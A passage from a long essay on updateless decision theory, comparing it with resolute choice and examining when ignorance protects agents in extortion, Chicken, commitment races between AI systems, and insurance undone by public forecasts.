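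Another of his examples, Procreation, doesn't involve a predictor. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make his life miserable, but he thinks his father followed FDT when facing the same decision. Suppose he values a childless life at 100, a miserable life with children at 60, and never having existed at 0. If *s* is the probability that his father's choice followed from the same decision procedure, then under FDT not having children is worth 100(1 − *s*) and having them is worth 60. FDT therefore recommends having children if *s* is above 40%, although he already exists and nothing he does will change that.

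Schwarz argues that this case shows FDT agents can have much worse lives than CDT agents. A defender could answer that families of FDT agents continue while families of selfish CDT agents die out. But this favours FDT only if people who are never born have done badly, and few would judge a decision theory that way.

Schwarz also suggests that an agent can resist blackmail by caring about different things. A proud man who would rather be ruined than give in has a good reason to refuse under CDT, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. Similarly, a hitchhiker who would feel worse about cheating the driver than about losing $1,000 will pay her. Such people can know all the facts and still act this way, so they don't need ignorance. Schwarz thinks a designer who wanted an agent to succeed in a world like ours should build one that follows CDT and cares about others. It would still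 take both boxes in transparent Newcomb, but he points out that such situations almost never arise. This is good practical advice, but it doesn't help an agent that cares only about money, because it works by changing what the agent wants.

### Three ways to follow a plan

Philosophers and economists studied conflicts between plans and later choices long before anyone proposed UDT. They distinguish three kinds of chooser:

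- A naive chooser adopts the plan that looks best now and drops it if another act looks better later.
- A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will prefer later and adopts only plans that it expects to carry out.
- A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out even if another act looks better by then.

Suppose a naive, a sophisticated and a resolute chooser each learn the rules of counterfactual mugging before Omega makes its prediction. The naive chooser intends to pay but changes its mind after losing the coin toss. Omega foresees this, so the naive chooser gets no prize if it wins. The sophisticated chooser knows that it would refuse, so it never plans to pay. Its expected gain is also zero, and it would pay up to $450 for a contract that bound it to pay Omega. The resolute chooser pays when it loses, and its expected gain is $450.

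Soto had called agents dynamically unstable if they want to commit to paying but refuse when they haven't committed. Sylvester Kollin, who writes on decision theory, objected that this doesn't make them dynamically inconsistent in the usual sense. An inconsistent agent makes a plan and then fails to follow it, which a sophisticated chooser never does, because it expects to refuse and then refuses. Soto explained that he meant an agent is stable if it never needs to bind itself. Kollin thought this came close to assuming the point in dispute, and asked why needing to bind oneself should count as irrational.

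His point matters for the value of information. The EDT agent that buys a blindfold in transparent Newcomb is a sophisticated chooser, because it foresees what it would do with the information and pays not to see it. A critic can object that this is expensive, but not that the agent's choices contradict its plans.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk produces the same conflict without a predictor. It lets an agent give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. The agent starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds each possible improvement multiplied by r(*p*), where *p* is the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose r(*p*) = *p*² and the agent tosses a coin. The agent gets 10 points for heads. After tails, it can take 3 points or toss again for either 8 points or nothing.

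Before the first toss, a plan to take the 3 points is worth 3 + 0.5² × 7 = 4.75, and a plan to toss again is worth more, at 0.75² × 8 + 0.5² × 2 = 5. But once the coin has landed tails, tossing again is worth only 0.5² × 8 = 2, so the agent prefers the 3 points. A sophisticated chooser with these attitudes expects to take the 3 points after tails, so it values the game at 4.75. It would therefore sacrifice up to a quarter of a point to choose before seeing how the first toss landed. A resolute chooser tosses again as planned even after seeing tails, so knowing the result does not leave it worse off.

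UDT as Dai defined it doesn't produce this conflict because it uses ordinary expected utility, which favours tossing again both before and after the first toss. Buchak argued that agents with her attitudes to risk could be rational as either sophisticated or resolute choosers, though critics have denied that sophistication is enough.

Edward McClennen, who gave the fullest defence of resolute choice in 1990, had to explain why the later self should obey the earlier one. As Piper explains in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, his answer was that the later self has an incentive to do so when being resolute gives the best result for the person's earlier and later selves together. The two selves are then like partners who both gain from an agreement. This works well for some of the cases in which UDT tells an agent to pay, but not for others. The following table compares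 an agent that must now carry out its policy with one that never had the policy:

| Case | Agent that carries out the policy | Agent without the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | safe, and $1,000 poorer | almost always left in the desert |
| Transparent Newcomb, box B full | $1,000,000 | almost always $1,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging, after losing | $100 poorer | loses nothing |
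| Bomb, after seeing it | burns to death | $100 poorer |

The hitchhiker and the agent with the full box are better off for having had their policies, even after carrying them out. The agent that lost Omega's toss and the one that faces the bomb are worse off, because all the benefit of their policies went to versions of them that don't exist. McClennen's incentive therefore gives these two agents no reason to carry out their policies.

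In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that when other people can tell what we are disposed to do, it is rational to be disposed to cooperate with others who will do the same, and to act on that disposition. Schwarz thinks FDT closely resembles this proposal and faults Yudkowsky and Soares for not discussing it. Gauthier later added that a person should carry out a plan only if they can still expect to do better by carrying it out than if they had never adopted it. By this test, the hitchhiker should pay the driver, but someone whose threat has failed to deter an attack shouldn't carry out the threat. The man who faces blackmail should pay his dollar, and the loser of Omega's toss should keep the $100.

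UDT also goes further than resolute choice, in which an agent keeps to a plan it has made, because Nesov's agent never made one. McClennen did consider the possibility that what matters is what one would have resolved if one had thought about it earlier. An agent that accepts this is very close to updateless, but it needs a reason to care about a resolution it never formed or benefited from.

### Does wanting to be a payer make paying rational?

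A defender of UDT can argue from what agents would choose to become. Before the toss, a sophisticated chooser would gladly turn itself into an agent that pays, while a UDT agent would not want to change. Philosophers call a theory self-recommending if an agent using it to choose among decision theories may choose that same theory. Demski thinks it counts heavily against CDT and EDT that they would often recommend adopting something like FDT for future problems, while FDT would recommend no change. Kollin agreed that sophisticated choice may undermine itself in this way, but thought the answer might depend on how one defines sophisticated choice.

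Wanting to have a trait doesn't generally show that the trait is rational. Yudkowsky granted this in the case of the superintelligence that rewards agents that choose alphabetically. No theory recommends itself in every environment either. A UDT agent would turn itself into a CDT agent if somebody offered it enough money. Schwarz and MacAskill both make this kind of point by describing environments in which FDT agents are punished for following FDT.

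Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair, since they aren't decision-determined in Yudkowsky's sense. MacAskill complains that they never define the fair cases precisely. Demski thinks single-player games with stated odds provide a clear enough definition. In those games a player's policy determines its expected payoff, and UDT finds the policy with the highest expected payoff, which makes the claim that it succeeds precise. But UDT drops the usual requirement that each part of the policy should also look best to a player who has reached that part, and critics of paying think a rational agent should meet that requirement.

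The wish to become a payer also depends on the stage of the game. A CDT agent would rewrite itself to pay only in games in which Omega hadn't yet made its prediction. An EDT agent would want to be a payer even after the prediction, but only until it learned that it had lost. So neither agent wants to be a payer in this game when Omega asks for the $100. Their earlier wish is a reason to pay now only if an agent should defer to its earlier point of view, which is what the argument was meant to show.

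In a discussion of this problem, Demski argued that we choose a decision theory while thinking about decisions in general, before we meet most of the cases to which it will apply. Paying looks best from that position, and someone who adopts a theory for that reason will still think paying is right when Omega arrives. His opponent accepted this for future games but wanted a reason to pay in a game that had already begun. Demski allowed that an agent might reasonably refuse a few times before accepting the policy. His argument is a good case for adopting UDT in advance, but it gives much less reason to pay to someone who meets Omega before thinking about decision theory.

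Dai himself is no longer sure that UDT is on the right track. He has suggested that its supporters should have presented it to philosophers as showing that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised, rather than as a clear advance. Indexical values are first on his list of unsolved problems. He isn't satisfied with falling back on CDT to accommodate them, because an agent that had indexical values and could rewrite itself would have an incentive to give up both CDT and those values. He also notes that UDT assumes an agent can inspect its own source code to work out which other decisions are linked to its own, which humans can't do.

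Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on theories of learning agents, replied that several of these problems now look easier, and that the intuition behind UDT is largely right even if the early attempts to formalise it were not. Dai remained doubtful because, in his experience, philosophical approaches that seem close to a solution often run into new problems.

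## Does it help when ignorance protects against other players?

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a threat has no effect on someone who can't hear it. If the threatener knows that her target can't hear, she has no reason to make the threat. Deafness can therefore protect people from others who would exploit their good sense.

Suppose an extortionist can threaten to wreck a man's car unless he pays her $100. Wrecking it would cost him $500 and her $10. She has told an accomplice to carry out any threat that fails, so she can't back down. Under both CDT and EDT, the man pays once he has heard the demand, because he would rather lose $100 than $500. She foresees this and threatens him. He would have paid up to $100 beforehand for earplugs that she could see, because she would gain nothing by threatening someone who couldn't hear her.

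A UDT agent doesn't need the earplugs if the extortionist can read his policy. If his policy is to refuse, a threat would cost her $10 and gain her nothing, so she doesn't make one.

But if she can't read his policy and assigns probability *p* to his giving in, a threat is worth 100*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 110*p* − 10 dollars to her. This is positive when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%, and she then threatens anyone who can hear. A hearing man who refuses loses $500, while a man she can see is deaf loses nothing because she doesn't threaten him.

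| The man | His loss if she can tell what he is like | His loss if she can't tell and *p* exceeds 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaf | $0 | $500 |
| Hears and pays | $100 | $100 |
| Hears and refuses | $0 | $500 |

Secret deafness is as useless as a secret policy. If the person making the threat doesn't know that her target can't hear her, she still makes her demand, gets no answer and has the car wrecked. Earplugs are better than a policy only because other people can see them more easily.

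### When others can't read the policy

A UDT agent whose policy is completely hidden should pay the $100, unless his decision is linked to the extortionist's estimate in some other way. Refusing wouldn't prevent the threat, so judged by his prior, it would cost him $500 instead of $100. He would also buy the earplugs.

Suppose she can read his policy with probability *v*, and otherwise relies on an estimate above 1/11. Refusing costs him 500(1 − *v*) dollars on average and paying costs $100, so he should refuse if *v* is greater than 80%. Even then, he does worse than if he were deaf. If *v* is 90%, he loses $50 on average and would pay up to that much for visible earplugs.

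A hidden policy can still stop threats if enough people reason alike. Suppose the extortionist can't predict what any individual will do but knows what share of people give in. A fraction *s* of the population uses the UDT agent's decision procedure, and a fraction *g* of everyone else gives in. If the group using that procedure refuses, the share of the population that gives in is *g*(1 − *s*), and she stops making threats when this falls below 1/11. If a fifth of the others give in, the group must make up more than 6/11 of the population, or about 55%. If all the others give in, it must make up more than 10/11, or about 91%. The group's refusal then protects everyone, including the people who would have given in. Members of a smaller group would each lose $500 without protecting anyone.

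An agent may find it hard to convince others that it is updateless. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) notes that updating works well for the vast majority of decisions, so observers will probably expect an agent to update. Commitments to unusual behaviour are also generally hard to make credible. A claim to be updateless is easy to make, and a person who intends to pay has as much reason to make it as one who intends to refuse.

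### When others know who is informed

Information can do harm even in games without threats. *'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1997) gives examples in which information helps every player, only the player who receives it, only a player who doesn't receive it, or nobody. It argues that the effect depends both on what the players know and on what they know about each other's knowledge. The only games it finds in which information can't hurt the player who receives it are zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, and only when the players share the same beliefs.

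Zero-sum games are different because extra information can't lower a player's equilibrium payoff. That payoff is exactly what the player could guarantee itself against the most hostile opponent, and an informed player can still use every strategy that ignores the information. The extortionist's game isn't zero-sum, because both sides lose if she carries out her threat.

Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, study a "maven", who knows something relevant to a game but doesn't play in it. They describe which outcomes the maven can make the game's only equilibrium by passing on information. The information can hurt the players. In Osborne's game, Column chooses between a safe action and a bet on which of two states holds. A maven who openly told Column the state would make Row cautious and cut Column's payoff from 2 to 0.75, so Column would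 pay up to 1.25 for the maven's silence.

Neyman's result about the positive value of information doesn't help Column here, because Row also learns that Column is informed. An updateless Column could still welcome the news if Row can read its policy. The simplest such policy is to play plainly no matter what the maven says, which gives Column the same payoff of 2 as before.

Column can do better still. Suppose it gambles in one of the two states and plays plainly in the other. Row doesn't know the state, so it expects ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1 from trusting Column, the same as it gets from being cautious. If Column gambles slightly less often, Row will trust it. Column then gets almost ½ × 3 + ½ × 2 = 2.5, which is more than it got in ignorance. Row gets little more than 1 instead of 2, so Row would now give up some of its payoff to keep Column uninformed.

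A player's behaviour can also reveal that it is informed. Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2002) report Gal-Or's finding that in Stackelberg markets, where one firm moves first and another follows, the first firm may be worse off with information that the second can infer.

### A manager who chooses not to see

Economists have also asked whether choosing what to observe can replace a commitment. Whitmeyer (2020), in *Bayesian Elicitation*, gives the example of a company executive who must decide whether to close a branch. The branch is viable with a probability of two thirds. The executive wants to close it only if it isn't viable, and gets 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one. The branch manager knows whether it is viable and must decide whether to buy new equipment. His payoffs are as follows:

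| The branch | Invests, stays open | Invests, closes | Doesn't invest, closes | Doesn't invest, stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viable | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Not viable | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

He would rather invest only if the branch is viable, but he cares more about keeping it open. If the executive watches his decision and closes the branch whenever he doesn't invest, he will invest even if the branch isn't viable, since that gives him 2 and not investing gives him 1. She then learns nothing from his decision. The best she can do is keep the branch open, which is right two thirds of the time.

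Suppose the executive stops watching and relies on a neutral colleague. The colleague reports "fine" whenever the manager invests. If he doesn't invest, the colleague tosses a coin to decide whether to report "fine" or "bad". The executive closes the branch only if she hears "bad". The manager of a hopeless branch now expects ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2 from not investing, which is as good as investing, so he is willing to reveal the truth. The executive makes the right decision in all the viable cases and half of the others, which is ⅔ + ½ × ⅓ = 5/6 of the time.

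An updateless executive could watch the manager herself and get the same 5/6. Her policy would be to keep the branch open if he invests and toss a coin if he doesn't. When he doesn't invest, she knows the branch isn't viable, but she still keeps it open half the time. An executive who updates would always close it in that case, and the manager would foresee this. The colleague's vague reports help the executive who updates because they prevent her from acting on a fact she couldn't ignore.

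Whitmeyer proves that anything a player in this position can achieve by limiting what she sees, she can also achieve by committing to a rule for responding to the other player's actions. To prove this, he works out how often she would take each action after each of the other player's possible actions, then has her commit to those frequencies. If she has only two possible actions and cares about the other player's behaviour only as evidence, the converse also holds, so choosing what to see is as good as committing. Under those conditions, learning something in advance never makes her worse off, although it can hurt her if she must watch everything and can't commit.

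These results support the idea that an updateless agent doesn't need ignorance, as long as the other player can see its rule. The branch manager must believe that the executive will really toss the coin. If he doesn't, the executive is better off with the colleague.

### Two drivers who both want to go first

In the examples so far, only one side has chosen a policy that ignores what it learns. The game of Chicken shows what can go wrong when both do so. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The following payoffs make a crash ten times as bad as being the only one to swerve:

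| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If A thinks B will go straight with probability *q*, going straight is worth (1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 1 − 11*q* to A, while swerving is worth −*q*. A should go straight if *q* is less than 10%.

Now suppose A can throw its steering wheel out of the window before the start. If B sees this and updates, it swerves and loses 1, because it would lose 10 in a crash. B would therefore prefer to wear a blindfold that A could see, since A would then gain nothing by throwing out the wheel.

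How much B gains from not seeing A's commitment depends on what the drivers would do if B couldn't see it. Chicken has three equilibria when neither driver sees what the other does. A goes straight and B swerves, B goes straight and A swerves, or each goes straight at random 10% of the time. B's payoff is −1 in the first, 1 in the second and −0.1 in the third. If B sees that A has committed to going straight, B swerves and gets −1, which is lower than those payoffs by 0, 2 and 0.9. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) argues more generally that changing what players can see may change the number of equilibria, leaving no well-defined way to compare the situations before and after. This problem doesn't arise when someone is playing only against nature.

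If A can read B's policy and will respond to it, an updateless B can look at A's car without harm. B's policy could be to go straight even if A has no steering wheel, in which case A would keep its wheel and swerve. But B gets this result by committing first, at least in the sense that A adapts to B's policy but not the reverse. Demski has described UDT as trying to move first in every game while also wanting to know how everyone else will react, but two players can't both succeed at this.

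### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who choose purely by expected consequences have reason to commit as early as possible. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats regardless of how those threats came about. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control how the others behave.

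An agent commits "first" if it commits before learning of the other's commitment, even if the other committed earlier by the clock. It may learn of that commitment by seeing the other's steering wheel on the road, or by thinking carefully about the other agent. Thinking can therefore be dangerous in the same way as looking. An agent that realises this may commit before it understands the situation well, and if both do so, they may crash.

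Kokotajlo describes two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but have slightly different ideas about what counts as bullying. The first considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The second uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Suppose they must divide $100, and the first system has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives $33.33 to the first system and $66.67 to the second, which is two thirds of each side's maximum. If each insists on its share under its own rule, their demands add up to $116.67, and they end up at war even though both want to be fair.

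One objection is that people rarely get into such fights. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system could bind itself much more firmly than a person can, by changing its own code. When he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't actually commit. Adopting UDT is like making many commitments at once, so an agent that adopts it too early could be stuck with the beliefs it had at the time. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, but he thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on them.

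### Would updateless agents race?

Yudkowsky, who thinks an updateless agent never needs to avoid a fact, also thinks that commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to an opponent that seems committed. His example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. If he considers $5 each fair and the proposer demands $6, he would accept with a probability slightly below five sixths, no matter how early the proposer committed to the demand. The proposer can then expect slightly less than $5, and would have done better to make a fair offer.

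The same approach works in Chicken. A driver who sees that the other has thrown out its steering wheel can go straight with probability *z*. The driver who threw out the wheel then has an expected payoff of (1 − *z*) − 10*z*, which is less than the 0 from swerving together if *z* is greater than 1/11. A participant in the discussion of Soto's views on updatelessness proposed this response, and argued that updateless agents shouldn't be in commitment races at all, because races occur only if the players would rather not learn what others have committed to, and a well-designed agent should never have that preference.

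A driver loses much less with this response than by always going straight, but it works only on bullies who take it into account. Suppose a driver goes straight 10% of the time when it sees that the other can't steer. Against a bully who has already committed without considering this, it loses 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 on average, instead of the 1 it would lose by swerving. If a fraction *u* of potential bullies will commit regardless, the driver loses an average of 1.9*u* per potential bully with this policy and 1 by always swerving. The policy is therefore better than always swerving if *u* is less than about 53%, while always going straight is better than always swerving only if *u* is less than 10%.

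Soto replied to Yudkowsky that the right policy depends on figures like these, which an agent must get from its prior. An agent that lets its actions depend on what the other side does can avoid a crash, but the other side may exploit this. The agent can prevent that by ignoring what the other side does, but then it may crash. Soto thinks no rule can settle which policy is better for every prior.

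Suppose that each driver in Chicken, with the payoffs in the table, must choose between a firm policy, which is to go straight whatever it learns, and a yielding policy, which is to swerve. If A thinks there is a 5% chance that B is firm, and B thinks there is a 20% chance that A is firm, A will be firm and B will yield. But if each thinks there is only a 5% chance that the other is firm, both will be firm. Each expects a payoff of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 but gets −10. Both have followed UDT correctly, but they crash because each thought the other would probably yield.

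Two blindfolded drivers could crash for the same reason. UDT has therefore let both drivers look without losing the benefit of ignorance, but here the ignorance that protects each driver also endangers both. If one of them had looked and updated, it would have swerved and lost only 1.

Soto doubts that even very intelligent agents would find a way around this, because the task becomes harder as the agents become more capable. Getting better at the board game Go makes it easier to beat a given human, but not a copy of oneself, because the copy is equally skilled. More intelligent agents can find better ways both to cooperate and to get a little more than their share.

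### Demands that don't fit together

Exact copies that know they run the same computation would both yield rather than crash, because being firm is worth −10 to each and yielding is worth 0. A driver doesn't need to be certain that the other is a copy. Suppose it thinks there is a probability *s* that the other runs the same computation, and that otherwise the other will certainly yield. Being firm is then worth (1 − *s*) − 10*s* and yielding is worth 0, so the driver should yield if *s* is greater than 1/11.

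DiGiovanni doubts that rival agents would usually be linked this closely. Two agents who both accept UDT may still differ in how they model the situation, what evidence they notice, and what shortcuts they use when an exact calculation would take too long. They may also have learned different bargaining methods from dealing with different kinds of opponent. These differences weaken the connection between their decisions, so neither can assume that if it makes a fair demand, the other will too.

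He also argues that conditional commitments, which can solve the prisoner's dilemma, don't solve this problem. A player in the prisoner's dilemma can submit a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Even a CDT agent can do this, because the other program reads its code and responds. The method works because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and need only a safe way to reach it. In Chicken or when dividing a sum of money, each player prefers a different agreement, and a commitment to be reasonable if the other player is doesn't settle which agreement is reasonable.

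Yudkowsky has suggested a way for agents with different ideas of fairness to compromise. Each starts with the outcome it considers fair, for example one worth 100 to each side. It will also accept an outcome worth 98 to itself and 99 to the other side, then one worth 96 and 98, and so on. The other side gets less with every step, so neither side gains by holding out for more than it thinks is fair. If their ideas of fairness aren't too far apart, they should reach an agreement that is somewhat wasteful but much better than a fight.

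DiGiovanni accepts that this works if both sides agree to it, but an agent may have a reason not to. Suppose one agent is almost certain that the other will back down. If the confident agent joins the scheme, the other knows that a disagreement will no longer lead to a costly fight and may ask for more, so the confident agent stays out. The other could promise not to ask for more, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved if the confident agent had stayed out, which may be harder to prove than an ordinary promise.

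He expects that intelligent agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflicts, since more opponents will accept fair demands than greedy ones. He also grants that being updateless could prevent some foolish commitments, such as one made by an agent that hadn't thought of another fair way to divide things. He objects only to the claim that updatelessness makes conflict impossible. The example of the two firm drivers supports him, and Yudkowsky's method for the ultimatum game doesn't refute his objection, because the method can't deter an opponent who never considers it.

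Yudkowsky has said that he doesn't know how to resolve a basic problem here, and that he was describing what a solution should look like. Dai has worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and reports little progress. He doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Kokotajlo is more hopeful that rational agents would manage at least as well as humans, partly because they could put off thinking about hostile opponents until they had learned more about bargaining in general.

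*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that each side should decide on its demand before examining the other side. Neither would then need to hurry, since its only deadline would be the moment it chose to look. To keep mistakes from becoming disasters, each side would punish excessive demands in proportion to their size. Suppose both sides demand 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point its own final share falls short of 51%. Each ends up with 47%. Under the same rule, two sides that each demanded 60% would keep only 20%, and two that each demanded two thirds would keep nothing.

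Within days, the post's author found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its policy and yield to any opponent that had committed without knowing about the exception. This seems to do the agent no harm, because such opponents would have made the same demand anyway. But if agents generally add the exception, an opponent that commits without thinking gets what it wants, so agents again have a reason to race to commit first. The author still thinks graded punishment could keep a small disagreement from becoming a large one.

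Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a different approach, which they call safe Pareto improvements. The parties leave their dispute as it is but agree to make a failure to settle it less harmful, so that neither is worse off whatever demands they make. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, published a research agenda on the idea in April 2026.

In Chicken, such an agreement might be to fit both cars with airbags, so that each driver loses 3 in a crash instead of 10. But a driver should then go straight if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is below one third, rather than below 10%. Two drivers who both put the chance at 20% would have swerved without the airbags and lost nothing. With them, both go straight and lose 3. The agreement is safe only if each driver continues to act as if it would lose 10 in a crash, and can convince the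 other that it will act this way.

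## Can it restore insurance that public information destroys?

Information hurts in the cases of the extortionist and the two drivers because the players want different things. It can also hurt people who would gladly have insured each other without it. Insurance works because nobody knows who will need it. Once everybody knows, the people who are safe have no reason to join.

### The Hirshleifer effect

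Suppose one of two farmers, Carla and David, will harvest 100 sacks of grain this year and the other will harvest nothing. Each is equally likely to get the harvest. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks they end up with, so the first few sacks matter much more than the last few. Without sharing, each farmer's expected utility is ½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5. If they sign a contract to split the harvest equally, each is certain to get 50 sacks, which gives a utility of √50, or about 7.07.

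Suppose a reliable forecaster announces who will be lucky before either farmer has signed. The lucky farmer prefers a utility of 10 to 7.07 and won't sign. The other would accept almost any terms but has nothing to offer in return. Before hearing the forecast, each farmer therefore has an expected utility of only 5. Since √25 is also 5, each would have given up as many as 25 of their 50 sacks to prevent the announcement.

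Public information can destroy insurance, which is known as the Hirshleifer effect. Hirshleifer (1971) argued in *The Private and Social Value of Information* that public news adds a "distributive risk" if it arrives before people can trade, because it may make what they own worthless. A community of people who dislike risk would pay an outsider who knew the news not to reveal it.

One person may still want to hear the forecast. If Carla alone heard it, and David suspected nothing, she could sign when she was going to be unlucky and refuse when she wasn't. Her expected utility would then be ½ × 10 + ½ × 7.07 = 8.54. Similarly, in Hirshleifer's numerical example, everyone owns the same claims to future corn, and learning how the harvest will turn out raises one person's expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21 if nobody else knows. If everyone learns it, prices change but nobody's consumption does,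 and expected utility stays at 9.54.

The forecast harms the farmers because it arrives before they sign the contract. If they signed first, it would do no harm, and Hirshleifer thought this order more realistic for markets, where people trade and discover information continuously. But signing first helps only if somebody will enforce the contract, since the lucky farmer will want to back out as soon as the forecast arrives. *Risk sharing with private and public information* (Denderski and Stoltenberg, 2017) studies insurance under contracts that are only partly enforceable.

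Hirshleifer also allowed that public news can be worth having when it improves production. Suppose the forecast lets the lucky farmer plant more and harvest *H* sacks instead of 100. Without insurance, each farmer expects ½√*H*, which reaches 7.07 only when *H* is 200. The forecast would have to double the harvest to make up for the insurance it destroys. *The Two Faces of Information* models both effects together. In its model, public information helps people protect themselves but makes it harder to trade risks. When trading risks would have protected them better, society is worse off with the information, even if it is free and precise.

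*Relational Communication* (2019) credits Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris with the more general explanation that informing people can add to the conditions an agreement has to meet. Before the forecast, the contract only had to be good for each farmer on average. Afterwards, it has to be acceptable to a farmer who knows she is the lucky one, and she would reject it.

### What two updateless farmers would do

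An updateless farmer still judges sharing by the prior. If both farmers follow the policy of giving away half of a good harvest whatever the forecast says, each expects 7.07 again, although the forecast is public and they have signed nothing. But each farmer chooses only one of the two policies. The unlucky farmer has nothing to give, so Carla's policy matters only if she is lucky, and David's only if he is. Carla's expected utility is as follows:

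| | David would share | David would keep everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Carla would share** | 7.07 | 3.54 |
| **Carla would keep everything** | 8.54 | 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Carla does better by 1.46 if she keeps everything, whatever David's policy is. If his policy doesn't depend on hers, under UDT she keeps all 100 sacks, because giving away 50 would bring her nothing in any possible world.

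To restore the insurance, the farmers therefore need both a link between their decisions and a prior that still gives weight to the world the forecast rules out. Treating their choices as outputs of the same computation provides only the link. Suppose Carla and David run the same computation, but Carla updates on the forecast before she decides. She then discards the world in which David is lucky, the only one where his sharing would help her, and keeps her grain. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma with a twin, by contrast, updatelessness made no difference.

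The link doesn't have to be certain. Suppose Carla thinks there is a probability *s* that David uses the same decision procedure as she does, and that otherwise his policy has nothing to do with hers. A policy of sharing half lowers her expected utility by 1.46, but adds 3.54 if the link exists. If her only options are to share half or nothing, she should share half when *s* is above 41%. If she can give any amount, her best gift with these utilities is 100*s*²/(1 + *s*²) sacks. That is 50 if the link is certain, 20 if *s* is one half, and about 1 if *s* is one tenth, so a weak link restores only a little of the insurance.

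A good forecast of Carla's policy could replace similarity. If David would share exactly when he predicts that Carla would, and his predictions are right more than about 71% of the time, she does better by being willing to share half than by keeping everything. But David has a reason to follow this policy only if Carla also predicts him. In that case, both may share because each expects the other to share, or both may refuse because each expects the other to refuse. A comment on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* makes the general point that choosing policies without updating is the best way to exploit existing coordination but doesn't establish coordination between separate agents.

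### Another person in Omega's place

Once Carla hears that she will be lucky, she is in the same position as an agent that has lost the toss in counterfactual mugging, with the forecast in place of the coin and David in place of Omega. By sharing when she is lucky, she loses 10 − 7.07 = 2.93 units of utility. Had she been unlucky, she would have gained 7.07 from David, about 2.4 times that loss. Omega's $1,000 was ten times the payment it asked for, so 55% accuracy was enough for Omega, but David must predict Carla with 71% accuracy.

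More importantly, Nesov stipulated that Omega rewards agents that would pay, but here David would have to make the same sacrifice as Carla, and nothing in the story guarantees that he would.

Dai had described a case with this structure in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. One agent wants only paperclips and another wants only staples. Omega gives the paperclip maximiser control of the universe if the millionth digit of pi is odd, and gives the staple maximiser control if it is even. The digit is odd, and the paperclip maximiser's universe can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, the staple maximiser's universe could have produced either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The staple maximiser now asks for control, arguing that before either of them knew the digit, both would have agreed to hand over control if they received it.

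If we treat the digit as a coin toss, that agreement would have raised the expected number of paperclips from 5 × 10⁹ to 5 × 10¹⁹. A participant in the discussion of Dai's post noticed that knowing the digit seems to lower expected utility here, whatever the digit is. The lucky farmer gains from the forecast, but even the winner of Dai's lottery gets a tiny fraction of what it could have expected without knowing the digit. The loser can't bargain, because it has nothing that an informed winner wants.

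Another participant would hand over control only if he were sure that the staple maximiser would do the same with their positions reversed. He said no human could persuade him, because he couldn't know that he and that person shared a decision procedure. Real farmers have the same difficulty. If the forecast is bad for David, he will assure Carla that he would have shared with her, but he has reason to say so whether or not it is true. A contract signed before the forecast would have needed a court to enforce it, but neither farmer would have had to know how the other thinks.

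### Which prior, and which split?

Two farmers whose decisions are firmly linked may still disagree about the odds. If Carla believes she has a probability *p* of being the lucky one, she values going it alone at 10*p*, so she prefers equal sharing to keeping everything only if *p* is below about 71%. Greater optimism reduces the insurance but doesn't end it. If each farmer gave themselves an 80% chance, both would still favour a policy in which the lucky one hands over about 6 sacks. They would value that policy at 8.25, compared with 8 for going it alone.

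Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes the United States and China in a similar position before a period of explosive progress in AI. Each country dislikes risk, and both agree that each has a 50% chance of a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead that would let it take almost everything. Both would therefore prefer some guaranteed division of future resources to the gamble. With the farmers' utilities, each country would accept any guaranteed share above 25%. If each put its own chance above 71%, no guaranteed division could satisfy both. Once one country was clearly ahead, it would have little reason to sign, like a farmer who has heard good news.

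Disagreement can also make people seek out public news. Hirshleifer's example is a horse race that costs $100 to stage and produces knowledge worth only $5. An owner convinced that his horse is the fastest might expect to win $90 by betting, which is too little to pay for the race alone. Several such owners could stage it together, although they can't all be right.

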